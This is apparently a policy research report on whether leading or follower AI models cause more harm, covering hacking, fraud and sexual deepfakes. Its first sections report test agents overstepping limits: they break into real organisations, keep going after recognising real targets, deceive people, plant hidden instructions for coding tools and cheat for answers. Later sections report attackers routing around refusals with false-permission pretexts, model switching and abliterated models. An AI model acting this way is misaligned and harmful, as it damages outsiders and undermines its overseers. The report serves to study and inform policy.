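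Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The company has an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible for the early part of each run, because the models had good reason to think that everything they found was part of the exercise. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and didn't stop. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise, partly because it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake.

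Anthropic's research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but warns that three incidents can't establish this. OpenAI's research model is a strong counterexample, because it was also new and did far more damage. What a developer rewards during training probably matters more than how recent the model is. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating.

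Anthropic found the break-ins on 24 July, although the earliest had happened in April. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed anything.

### The British government's test

The UK government's testers at AISI had a similar problem the same month. On 28 July, AISI's security team detected unusual transfers of data out of its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

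Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes seventeen of the actions to Claude Mythos 5 and two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents contacted real people with malicious files, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools, and left accounts that later agents could use. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm. AISI is unsure how far the model understood that the people were real.

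None of these agents escaped. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters, which probably explains much of the difference between its rate of 8% of runs and Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500. AISI's rate also includes failed attempts, while Anthropic's covers only successful break-ins.

But the set-up can't be the whole explanation, because five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action. Those five may not have been capable enough to think of contacting strangers, or they may have given up sooner. The other two were among the best available at hacking. AISI called the most serious case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Of the three sets of incidents, this one gives the clearest sign that the newest models behave differently from others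 under the same conditions.

### Do followers behave the same way?

At least one open-weight model has cheated in a similar way. In August 2026 the American start-up Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached the internet during a hacking test, found the answers on a public website and copied them. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, reports that the model found loopholes in the environment meant to isolate it.

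Kimi K3 did not attack anyone. This may be weak evidence of restraint, because the answers were freely available and it did not need to break in anywhere to get them.

People disagree about who was at fault. According to the technology writer Heath Callahan, Frontier Security blames the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI, which makes the testing software that Frontier Security used, blames how the company configured it. Frontier Security replied that it had kept the default settings, the Chinese journalist 衡宇 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*. Both sides could be right, because the test left a way out, as Anthropic's did, and the model used it.

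There is more evidence from controlled experiments. Reuters reporters examined more than 200 documents for *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. They found no evidence that any of these agents had independently escaped to the wider internet or avoided being shut down. That is consistent with the Kimi K3 case only if escaping through an opening the testers had left doesn't count as "independently" escaping.

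In one of these studies, agents competed for a customer's contract in a simulated tender. Agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made false claims in 84% to 88% of sessions, according to The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*. American models behaved similarly. So there is little sign that follower models are more honest, even though they are less skilled.

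Two of the Chinese cases happened during development, like the one at OpenAI. Researchers building ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that it had connected to an outside computer and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency before security systems stopped it. In September, DeepSeek said that agents in its training system had tried to get answers through unintended channels, and some had tried to forge user requests and bypass safeguards. Follower models also go through a period before release when only their developers can see what they do.

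Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that the Chinese examples show the same warning signs as the American ones "in less capable systems". He doesn't think they are particularly dangerous yet, but he expects the agents to misbehave more competently as they improve. The best reading of the comparison seems to be that leading models and their followers are both inclined to cheat, and that so far they differ in how much damage they can do while cheating.

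A case from October shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of model is responsible. Agents on computers belonging to the Chinese company Tencent made 2,818 recorded attempts to get information, such as which entrance people use at a zoo, from Alibaba's map service, Amap. When Amap blocked them, they tried other methods, and most of the attempts failed. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* says this is apparently the first such incident a major Chinese company has acknowledged, and that it was less serious than the American ones.

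Tencent said it had been testing other companies' models, but nobody has publicly identified those models. Some of the agents told researchers they were Claude, which the researchers thought unlikely, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*.

The lack of a Chinese case as bad as the Hugging Face break-in is only weak evidence that later, cheaper models are safer. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told Reuters that incidents in China might not be publicly reported. Anthropic learned of its own cases only by searching its records, months after the first one, and nobody could do such a search for every copy of an open-weight model.

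### Rules that begin at public release

A rule that applies only when a developer releases a model would never have covered the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it. It also wouldn't have covered Anthropic's research model at the time of its attack. The victims in both cases were outsiders who hadn't agreed to take part in a test.

Requiring more safety tests before release wouldn't be enough, and could make this problem worse. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened during tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards turned off so the testers could see what the models could do. More tests would mean more runs under these conditions. A useful rule would also have to cover how testers isolate the models, who monitors the runs and who can stop them.

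OpenAI has since adopted some requirements of this kind. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests that involve tools. After one of the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the training or test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But a rule that applied only to AI developers would not cover outside testers such as AISI, Irregular and Frontier Security.

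These precautions are also much easier to require of a few large organisations than of everyone who downloads a follower. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. A small company could then give one of them a hacking exercise, accidentally leave it connected to the internet, and have no security team to notice what it did.

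## Which models people have used for hacking, fraud and propaganda

If criminals wait for cheap, downloadable models, those later models are the main problem. If they use leading commercial models as soon as these go on sale, the first model to reach a capability is dangerous too, despite its safeguards.

In the best-documented cases, criminals mostly used closed models through services that can monitor their use, often with an open-weight model as a backup. None of these cases is known to involve a model that its developer had kept from the public. But the published cases may understate the use of open-weight models, because companies have logs of how customers use the models they host, while nobody has such logs for downloaded copies.

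### Misuse of closed models

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its tool for running Claude as a programming agent, in an extortion campaign. The agent scanned networks, collected passwords and broke into systems. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services.

That November, Anthropic described an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002. Hackers linked to China used Claude against about 30 technology companies, financial firms and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only at a few important points, according to ITnews' *ШІ практично самостійно провів найбільшу кібератаку у світі*.

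Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covered eight months of misuse. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of only answering questions. One group, whose methods resembled those of the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, attacked Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that the group used AI to build a system that rewrote its malware whenever security software detected it, until the malware went undetected.

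Accounts of these attacks usually name Claude but not the version, so we know the attackers used a leading family of models but not whether they used its newest model. Monitoring eventually caught them, though in the extortion case the criminal had already been at work for weeks.

Some misuse doesn't need a leading model. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for phones, sends a description of the victim's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. The model replies with taps and swipes for the program to perform, according to Secure Blink's *Google discovers AI engineered zero day exploit bypassing security stacks*. Choosing where to tap is easy, so an open-weight model could probably do it too, and Google couldn't cut off the criminals' access to it.

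### Attacks that may have used several models

In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen control panels that hackers had accidentally left open to the internet. The panels were running Cairn, a free program that gives AI agents a goal and coordinates their work toward it. One Chinese-speaking hacker had sent agents to attack more than 1,200 websites since 25 September. The agents had broken into sites belonging to over 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere.

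The hacker's instructions were less than 100 characters long, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per break-in, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*.

TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that Fagerland thinks the hacker probably used Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, but found this very difficult to determine. Claude Code can run other companies' models, so the hacker may have used Claude for part of the work or not at all. The $5,000 figure doesn't come from a bill, so we can't tell whether the hacker paid for a hosted service or ran DeepSeek's open weights on other machines.

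The models are clearer in a case that the start-up Straiker reported on 21 October. A group called CyberCartel had targeted more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America with Claude, Grok (from Elon Musk's SpaceX) and Moonshot's Kimi. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* describes how the system worked:

1. A Claude model, running in the coding app Cursor, coordinated the attack.
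2. The group told the models that it was doing academic research or an authorised security test.
3. If Claude or another model refused a request, the system sent it to Kimi.
4. If Kimi refused too, the system used attack code that the group had already written.

Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* describes the 400 banks as targets, not confirmed break-ins. Straiker found a database with 4,493 records, including passwords and 903 account numbers, but it didn't name the banks. Journalists at The Information checked stolen data from one institution. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) notes that the rest still needs independent confirmation.

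The hacking gang CyberCartel achieved a lot with versions of Claude and Grok that anyone could pay for. It apparently didn't use Anthropic's Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*.

Kyle Chan had expected malicious users to look for the least restricted system, while Williams and colleagues had suspected that criminals might find it hard to switch models. CyberCartel's system switched between models automatically, but it began with closed models and used Kimi as a substitute, so the group doesn't seem to have been looking only for the weakest safeguards.

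### A tool that works with any model

On the same day as Straiker's report, Microsoft said that hackers aligned with the Chinese state, whom it calls Storm-0940, had attacked hundreds of organisations with ARTEX. ARTEX is an open-source security testing tool in which one AI agent plans an attack and others carry it out.

Storm-0940 tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers, at up to 2,900 attempts a minute. Most of the attempts failed, but in several cases the group gained powerful access in under three hours. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quotes Microsoft's description of ARTEX as a tool that "can use any AI model". Microsoft didn't say which model Storm-0940 had chosen.

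A later analysis by Microsoft explains why it is hard to find out which models attackers used. Users can connect ARTEX to leading models, open-weight models or models with their refusals removed. If one account reaches its limit, the program switches to another account or provider, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*. One attack might therefore involve several models, and no single developer would see all of it.

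ARTEX is a good example of what Kembery calls a capability key, something that gets more out of existing models. A GitHub user published it in July 2026. The code disappeared from GitHub in October, but copies remained. By late November researchers had found more than 130 variants, and Microsoft had named six Chinese and North Korean groups that used it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

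The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, links that autumn's rise in attacks to models that can hack as well as human experts or better. That's probably part of the explanation. But the rise also came a few months after the release of a free tool that makes older models more useful to attackers, so we can't tell from the timing alone which generation of models was responsible.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes a similar system called exploit_agent, which Google's analysts found on a server its operator had left exposed. The system compares popular web software before and after each security update, identifies the flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and attacks sites that haven't installed the update. It uses both leading models and models that run locally, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos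 de ciberdelincuentes*.

Exploiting a flaw that developers have already fixed takes a less capable model than finding an unknown one, because the fix shows where the flaw is. Google thinks most attackers still exploit fixed flaws, but do it faster than before. Exploits of previously unknown flaws rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, a small increase given that exploits overall nearly doubled between January and August. But there were 22 in August, and if the number stays that high, it would suggest that attackers have started to benefit from the newest abilities.

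### What attackers do when a model refuses

In November 2026, the security company Acronis reported the clearest case of someone attacking with downloaded models. Its report *BOSSAI* describes one person in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries.

The attacker first tried commercial models, which helped build the system but refused every request to find or exploit a flaw. Chinese open-weight models also refused. So the attacker switched to abliterated models, which had been modified to stop refusing requests, and ran them without any AI company's involvement.

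The altered models were worse at the job. They made mistakes, produced more data than one person could handle, and had limited computing power. They skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task. According to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*, they found 489 targets at 45 Thai universities but got data from only three universities. Still, the attacker took medical data from emergency services in Taipei.

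So the refusals made the attacks less effective without preventing them. Unmodified open-weight models refused, so their developers' safety training had some effect until someone removed it.

Other criminals have had much less trouble with refusals. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* studied the logs that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on people's computers. Most of the attackers in those logs claimed to own the systems they were attacking, said they were taking part in a hacking competition, or split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces, and didn't need clever jailbreaks.

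One user, who knew little about programming, seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions and asked a model for a program that would use them to overload other people's websites. The model wrote the basic program before it objected. Another attacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one, which did the work without objecting.

The two reports may differ because the attackers told the models different things. CyberCartel got help by pretending to have permission. The attacker in Taiwan might have got help the same way, but Acronis doesn't know how the models would have reacted to a fake letter of permission.

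The most direct evidence on whether criminals need the newest models is a case described by OALABS researchers. An attacker with questionable skills gave vague instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the models found exposed services, wrote exploits and collected data. Both were among the best models when they came out in late 2025. A Lawfare article argues that the attacker could now get the same result from Qwen 3.6, which can run on a local machine.

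This may be true for simple attacks, but it's not obvious. One version of Qwen 3.6 is weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 by Epoch AI's general measure. The local models' mistakes in the Taiwanese case are another reason for doubt. The least skilled attackers may need the best models, because a vague instruction leaves more for the model to work out.

### Stolen accounts and criminal chatbots

Criminals can use a closed model without giving its developer their names. Google describes a growing trade called "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's cloud account and use its access to AI models. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and the worst cases reached $1 million.

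Some criminals resell this access through shops that spread customers' requests across many stolen accounts. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Account checks are much less useful against these shops, because the developer sees a legitimate customer's account, and perhaps only a small part of what each criminal is doing. Anthropic revoked a compromised credential after Straiker's report, so CyberCartel may also have been using someone else's access.

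People pay for stolen access to closed models, which suggests that free open-weight models can't do everything they want or are too much trouble to run. Either would give criminals a reason to keep using closed models even after a cheaper model catches up.

Amazon used decoys that imitated popular AI services and found similar theft. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, attackers' agents sent the decoys requests that included records of their own campaigns. In the largest ARTEX campaign, agents stole access to AI models and used it to look for more credentials, according to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*.

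Criminals also sell their own chatbots, and buyers can't always know what they're getting. WormGPT and EvilGPT relied on jailbreaks of existing models. The developer of Xanthorox, a later chatbot, claims it uses custom-built models on private servers. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* notes that nobody can verify the developer's claims about privacy, and a seller has reasons to exaggerate the other claims too.

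A legal business can offer something similar. Fame Systems (2026) reported that in September 2026 a start-up called Abliteration AI began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 modified to refuse fewer requests, for uses such as offensive hacking and security testing. Customers use the model as a service rather than downloading it, so the company could monitor them. Z.AI, which released GLM-5.3 as a free download, has no control over the service. An attacker who couldn't afford the hardware to run GLM-5.3 could rent this version.

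### Fraud and propaganda

There is less detailed evidence about fraud and propaganda than about hacking, partly because neither requires breaking into anything. A scammer may only need a convincing message, which many models can write.

Cisco Talos describes one bulk-email operation in unusual detail. The operator had tens of millions of addresses and wanted to know which ones still worked, so the system sent people a fake notice of a privacy policy change. An AI built and ran most of the system. At first it warned that the messages were close to phishing. When the operator claimed that the recipients were former users of the website, the AI accepted the claim and invented a reason to ignore evidence that it was false.

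The same operator planned to advertise a mobile game with emails about a political rivalry in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Later drafts falsely claimed that one side had overtaken the other. The logs show that the AI wrote these emails, but not that anyone sent them. The project had many technical problems, and Gmail limited its messages because they failed a basic authentication check. People attempting this kind of fraud might gain more from learning how email works than from using a better model.

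More sophisticated fraud can combine several kinds of AI. Amazon's decoys recorded one campaign that used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. The deepfake software could easily have come from a different developer than the language model that ran the campaign.

Google says that the people behind influence campaigns have also started to use groups of AI agents. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports about accounts it banned for running such campaigns, but these cover only OpenAI's own customers. When someone uses a downloaded model to write social media posts, the model's developer has no record of it, and readers may not realise that a model wrote the posts or be able to tell which one did.

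### The cases side by side

The dates in the table are when the attacks became public, and "service" means a model that someone else hosts.

| Case | Date | Model | Mode of access | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations | August 2025 | Claude, version not given | Service | Anthropic |
| GTG-1002, espionage against about 30 targets | November 2025 | Claude, version not given | Service | Anthropic |
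| Low-skilled attacker with vague instructions | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Services | OALABS |
| Espionage against Ukrainian targets | September 2026 | Claude, version not given | Service | Anthropic |
| Websites of over 100 companies | October 2026 | Probably DeepSeek, possibly also Claude | Unclear | NorForge, from exposed control panels |
| Storm-0940's attacks with ARTEX | October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Microsoft |
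| CyberCartel, over 400 financial targets | October 2026 | Claude, Grok and Kimi | Services for Claude and Grok, unclear for Kimi | Straiker, partly from a copied database |
| exploit_agent, apparently aimed at French websites | November 2026 | Leading and local models, not named | Services and downloaded weights | Google, from an exposed server |
| BOSSAI, hundreds of targets in 11 countries | November 2026 | Commercial models to build the system, altered open-weight models to attack | Services and downloaded weights | Acronis, from a misconfigured server |

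The table contains only cases that someone discovered, investigated and chose to publish, so counting its rows can't establish that closed models cause most of the harm. Different companies may also describe the same attackers under different names. For example, Unit 42 (a group of security researchers) and Trend Micro each report two AI-assisted campaigns in Latin America, and these might overlap.

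### How much the evidence leans towards closed models

Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with closed models and 1,000 with downloaded ones, and investigators discover 20% of the closed-model attacks and 2% of the others. Closed models will then account for 200 of the 220 known attacks, or about 91%, although their true share is half.

More generally,

known ratio = true ratio × (*d*<sub>closed</sub> / *d*<sub>downloaded</sub>)

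where each *d* is the share of attacks of that kind that investigators discover and connect to a model. Nobody knows either number, so we can't work backwards from the published cases to the true ratio.

No one seems to have published a useful count of misuse cases by type of model. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind sorted about 200 reported cases, mainly by the tactics people used. The security company CrowdStrike found that attackers who used AI increased their operations by 89% in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. That figure doesn't separate open from closed models either.

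A company that logs the use of its models may still be slow to detect misuse. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to distillation by Alibaba, through over 3,500 accounts it considered fraudulent. If activity on that scale can continue for weeks, a careful criminal with one account could escape notice for much longer. Companies can also choose what to publish, and Anthropic benefits from showing that its monitoring works.

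Systems and data that attackers failed to protect are probably fairer evidence. NorForge, Google, Straiker and Acronis each found some, and open-weight models appear in all four cases, though only probably in NorForge's. Anthropic's three cases name only Claude, as we should expect from a company looking at its own customers.

But four cases are very few, and they come from attackers careless enough to be found. Researchers also tend to look for well-known tools such as Cairn, so they would miss someone who ran a downloaded model on one computer. The logs that Cisco Talos studied are biased in the opposite direction, since they come mostly from tools for using hosted models.

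Closed models have helped with real attacks despite their safeguards, and that would remain true even if many cases involving open-weight models have gone undetected. In August 2026, experts who spoke to Mother Jones were mainly worried that open-weight models would soon give every hacker the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Two months later, CyberCartel's attacks showed that models with safeguards were already useful to criminals.

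Two of the attackers tried several models. The attacker in Taiwan went from closed models to altered open ones and got worse results. CyberCartel's system tried its other models before Kimi. Detection bias affects which attackers we hear about, but not the order in which these two tried their models. They may not be typical, though, since attackers who began with downloaded models are the hardest to find.

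The evidence doesn't support the claim that criminals rarely use open-weight models, or that the cheaper models that followed have added little risk. We also can't tell from it how often criminals use the newest model on sale, because most accounts of misuse leave out the model version.

Victims' records would fill only some of these gaps. They can show how fast an attack was and sometimes which program ran it. ARTEX, for example, can leave recognisable default text in its web requests. But the instructions to the model and its answers pass between the attacker's computer and the model's host, or stay on the attacker's computer, so the victim never sees them.

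Investigators could learn much more from seized computers. On the server in the Taiwanese case, Acronis found over 90,000 files and about nine gigabytes of logs, including chat histories that show what the models refused. If a computer had a downloaded model on it, investigators could also examine the weights to identify the version and check whether someone had altered it. Police could record these details for every hacker and fraudster whose computers they seize, including those who used no AI. Their sample would still miss criminals who never get caught, but it wouldn't depend on an AI company detecting the crime first.

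## Which models people have used for sexual images and deepfakes

Sexual images and deepfakes are probably the strongest candidate for a harm caused mostly by the models that follow the first one. A fake sexual photograph only has to look real, and for several years people have been able to download models that make convincing ones. Most of the evidence points to these open models. The big exception is Grok, a closed service, which made about two to three million sexualised images in a fortnight around New Year 2026.

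### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the number of these videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and that 65% of them were in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

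Realistic AI-generated material is still a small part of reported child sexual abuse imagery. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing such material in 2025. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds, so about one in 640 contained realistic AI material.

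But that part is growing quickly. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the charity assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. That is nearly three times the average monthly rate in 2025.

Some of this material harms children who have already been abused. The IWF has found downloadable models that offenders trained on photographs of known victims. One of those victims is now in her twenties, and the abuse in her photographs took place before she was nine.

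Open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for these offenders, according to IWF, because no company sees what someone does with a model on their own computer. Some forums even ban users who try to make this material with commercial services such as Grok Imagine, since members worry that the company could identify them. Monitoring seems to deter these offenders from using closed models.

The charity bases its judgement on watching offenders' forums and doesn't publish a count by model. People on those forums are probably more careful than the average offender, so the forums may understate the use of commercial services. The analysts also can't see models and images that offenders keep offline or share through encrypted networks, which could bias the judgement the other way.

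The rise from 13 videos to thousands in a year suggests that a model's capability still matters up to a point. We would expect such a rise if downloadable video models had just become good enough to make such videos, although IWF doesn't identify the models used. IWF also expects offenders to benefit from advances that appear first in closed models.

### Models made to depict a particular person

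People can adapt an open image model to produce pictures of a particular person and then share the adapted version (a "variant"). In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) looked for these variants on two model-sharing websites, Civitai and Hugging Face. They relied on the sites' names, descriptions, tags and download counts for the variants, and didn't generate any images themselves.

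"Deepfakes on Demand" reports almost 35,000 image model variants meant to depict real people, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. The researchers also collected 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open models, and checked by hand which ones were for deepfakes. Of about 2,000 deepfake variants, 96% depicted women. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

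Not all of these variants were for sexual images. Civitai's rules already banned sexual images of real people, so the researchers had to infer a variant's purpose from warning signs in its tags and description. The download count is also a poor measure of harm, because one person might never use a variant they download while another makes thousands of pictures with it.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask for sexual images of real people and others make them. Between 27 January and 8 March 2026, the researchers found 24,105 AI-generated items, about a third of them videos. They then used a commercial detection program to estimate which model had made each one.

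| Type of item | Most common source | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a fully generated scene | Stable Diffusion family, 42.4% | Flux, 15.3% |
| Videos | Wan, 66.5% | Hunyuan, 7.3% |

All four are families of open models. The program's guesses could be wrong, and they don't show whether someone downloaded a model or used a website that runs it. The researchers also left out photographs in which AI had altered only the clothing, because the program couldn't reliably trace them. Even so, this is much better evidence than we have for hacking.

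About 56% of the items depicted people who weren't celebrities. Earlier research had found mostly celebrities, partly because it studied websites that only allowed them. Cui and colleagues think the difference also reflects a change in the tools. Older methods needed many photographs of the victim, which are easy to find for an actress but not for a classmate, and newer ones need far fewer.

### Why an old model is good enough

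Stable Diffusion first came out in 2022, so many of the people on 4chan in 2026 were using descendants of a model more than three years old. A hacker's model becomes less useful as companies fix their software, but there is no equivalent fix for a photograph. Once a fake is convincing, a better model adds little to the harm done to the person shown.

Image models are also small enough that many of them run on a home computer, unlike the largest open language models.

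Better models still have some effect. Hawkins and colleagues found that people made deepfake variants faster after Flux came out in August 2024. But Flux was downloadable, so this is mainly evidence about the newest open model rather than the newest closed one.

Most users don't need to adapt a model themselves. On the 4chan board, a small group of skilled people did most of the work for everyone else, and the most active of them made 780 items. Others could download ready-made model variants. Tse and colleagues feared the same pattern for language models.

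Removing sexual material before training hasn't solved the problem either. Wan's developers say they filtered inappropriate content out of its training data, but people have since trained the model further to produce such content. Filtering may work better in biology, because the removed knowledge is much harder to find than pornography.

### The Grok images

On 29 December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, gave its users a feature for altering real photographs with its chatbot, Grok. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children in photographs, and the account posted the results publicly.

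*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. There are two main estimates of how many were sexualised.

The New York Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether each image was sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

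The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and included men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH classified 12,995 of the images, or 65%, as sexualised. From this, it estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period were sexualised.

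Sampling error is small relative to an estimate this large, but the result depends heavily on how the CCDH defined a sexualised image. It counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear and didn't assess whether they had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. So we have a fairly good estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made, but not of how many were abusive. A smaller study suggests that the share was high. A doctoral researcher in Dublin analysed about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors, according to The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X*.

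The CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which suggests about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Even the low end is more than twice the number of AI-generated items that the IWF identified in all of 2025. However, the IWF counts only material that meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse, and many of the Grok images might not.

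On 8 January X restricted image-making through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still fulfilled requests for leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website still made sexual content in private, and the app reportedly still undressed real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

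Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations. But the American response was weak at first. On 19 January, Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described the tool as still operating there with limited government intervention.

### Does Grok change the answer?

Grok, a closed model, made at least 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, over 300 times the daily number of items that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan. The 4chan images were more explicit, and 4chan is only one of many places where people share such images. Even so, Grok's output makes it hard to argue that closed models play only a small part in image abuse.

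However, people had been making fake nudes with open models for years before Grok, so Grok was a follower in this respect too, although a closed one. It made the process more convenient and gave the images a huge audience. Anyone on X could ask for an image in a public reply, at first for free, and the person in the photograph and all their followers might see the result.

The case is strong evidence that the danger doesn't come only from downloadable models. It is much weaker evidence that the danger comes from the first model to reach a new capability, because the ability was already common when a company released it to an enormous number of people without adequate safeguards.

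### Changing a service and withdrawing a download

A company can restrict the use of its closed model, but only if it chooses to. Every request went through X's own computers, so X could sharply reduce the number of images within a day. It did so ten days after the feature launched, and it left other ways to use Grok open.

Even a company willing to act can do much less when the models are downloadable. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), Civitai announced on 27 May 2025 that it would remove all deepfakes of identifiable people, including the 35,000 variants from the Oxford research. People had already downloaded those variants millions of times.

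Copies of deleted variants also reappear elsewhere. Nearly all the sexual variants that 4chan users shared came through a single archive, and the original host had deleted 63% of the archive's variants at least once. This figure probably overstates how often variants survive deletion, since people use the archive because it keeps deleted variants.

Closing a website where people share the images may not help much either. In late April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such images and requires platforms to remove them. Within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three other sites, using activity in their other pornographic sections to estimate how much deepfake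 activity there would have been without the vote and the shutdown.

Deepfake activity on all three sites rose above that estimate. On one site, the increase began before either event, so people leaving MrDeepfakes can't account for all of it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also found no evidence that the three sites were removing material, so their result shows how little people responded to the prospect of a law. Strict enforcement might have worked better.

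Britain has gone further and made it illegal to adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material or to give such a model to others. Developing one carries up to five years in prison. This seems a sensible approach to open models, because it applies to the person who makes the abusive version, however small the model is. A law based on training compute would miss nearly all of these models. But police still have to find the people involved, many of whom work offline and in private.

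### Impersonation by voice and video

A criminal who fakes a relative's voice on the phone, or a manager's face on a video call, only has to fool one person for a few minutes, often over a poor connection. This kind of fraud probably doesn't need the best available model either.

It's much less clear whether these criminals prefer open models. We don't know, for example, whether the attackers who used live deepfakes against cryptocurrency exchanges downloaded the software or paid for a service. A live call may also leave no recording, so investigators can't always trace the model the way Cui and colleagues did with the images on 4chan.

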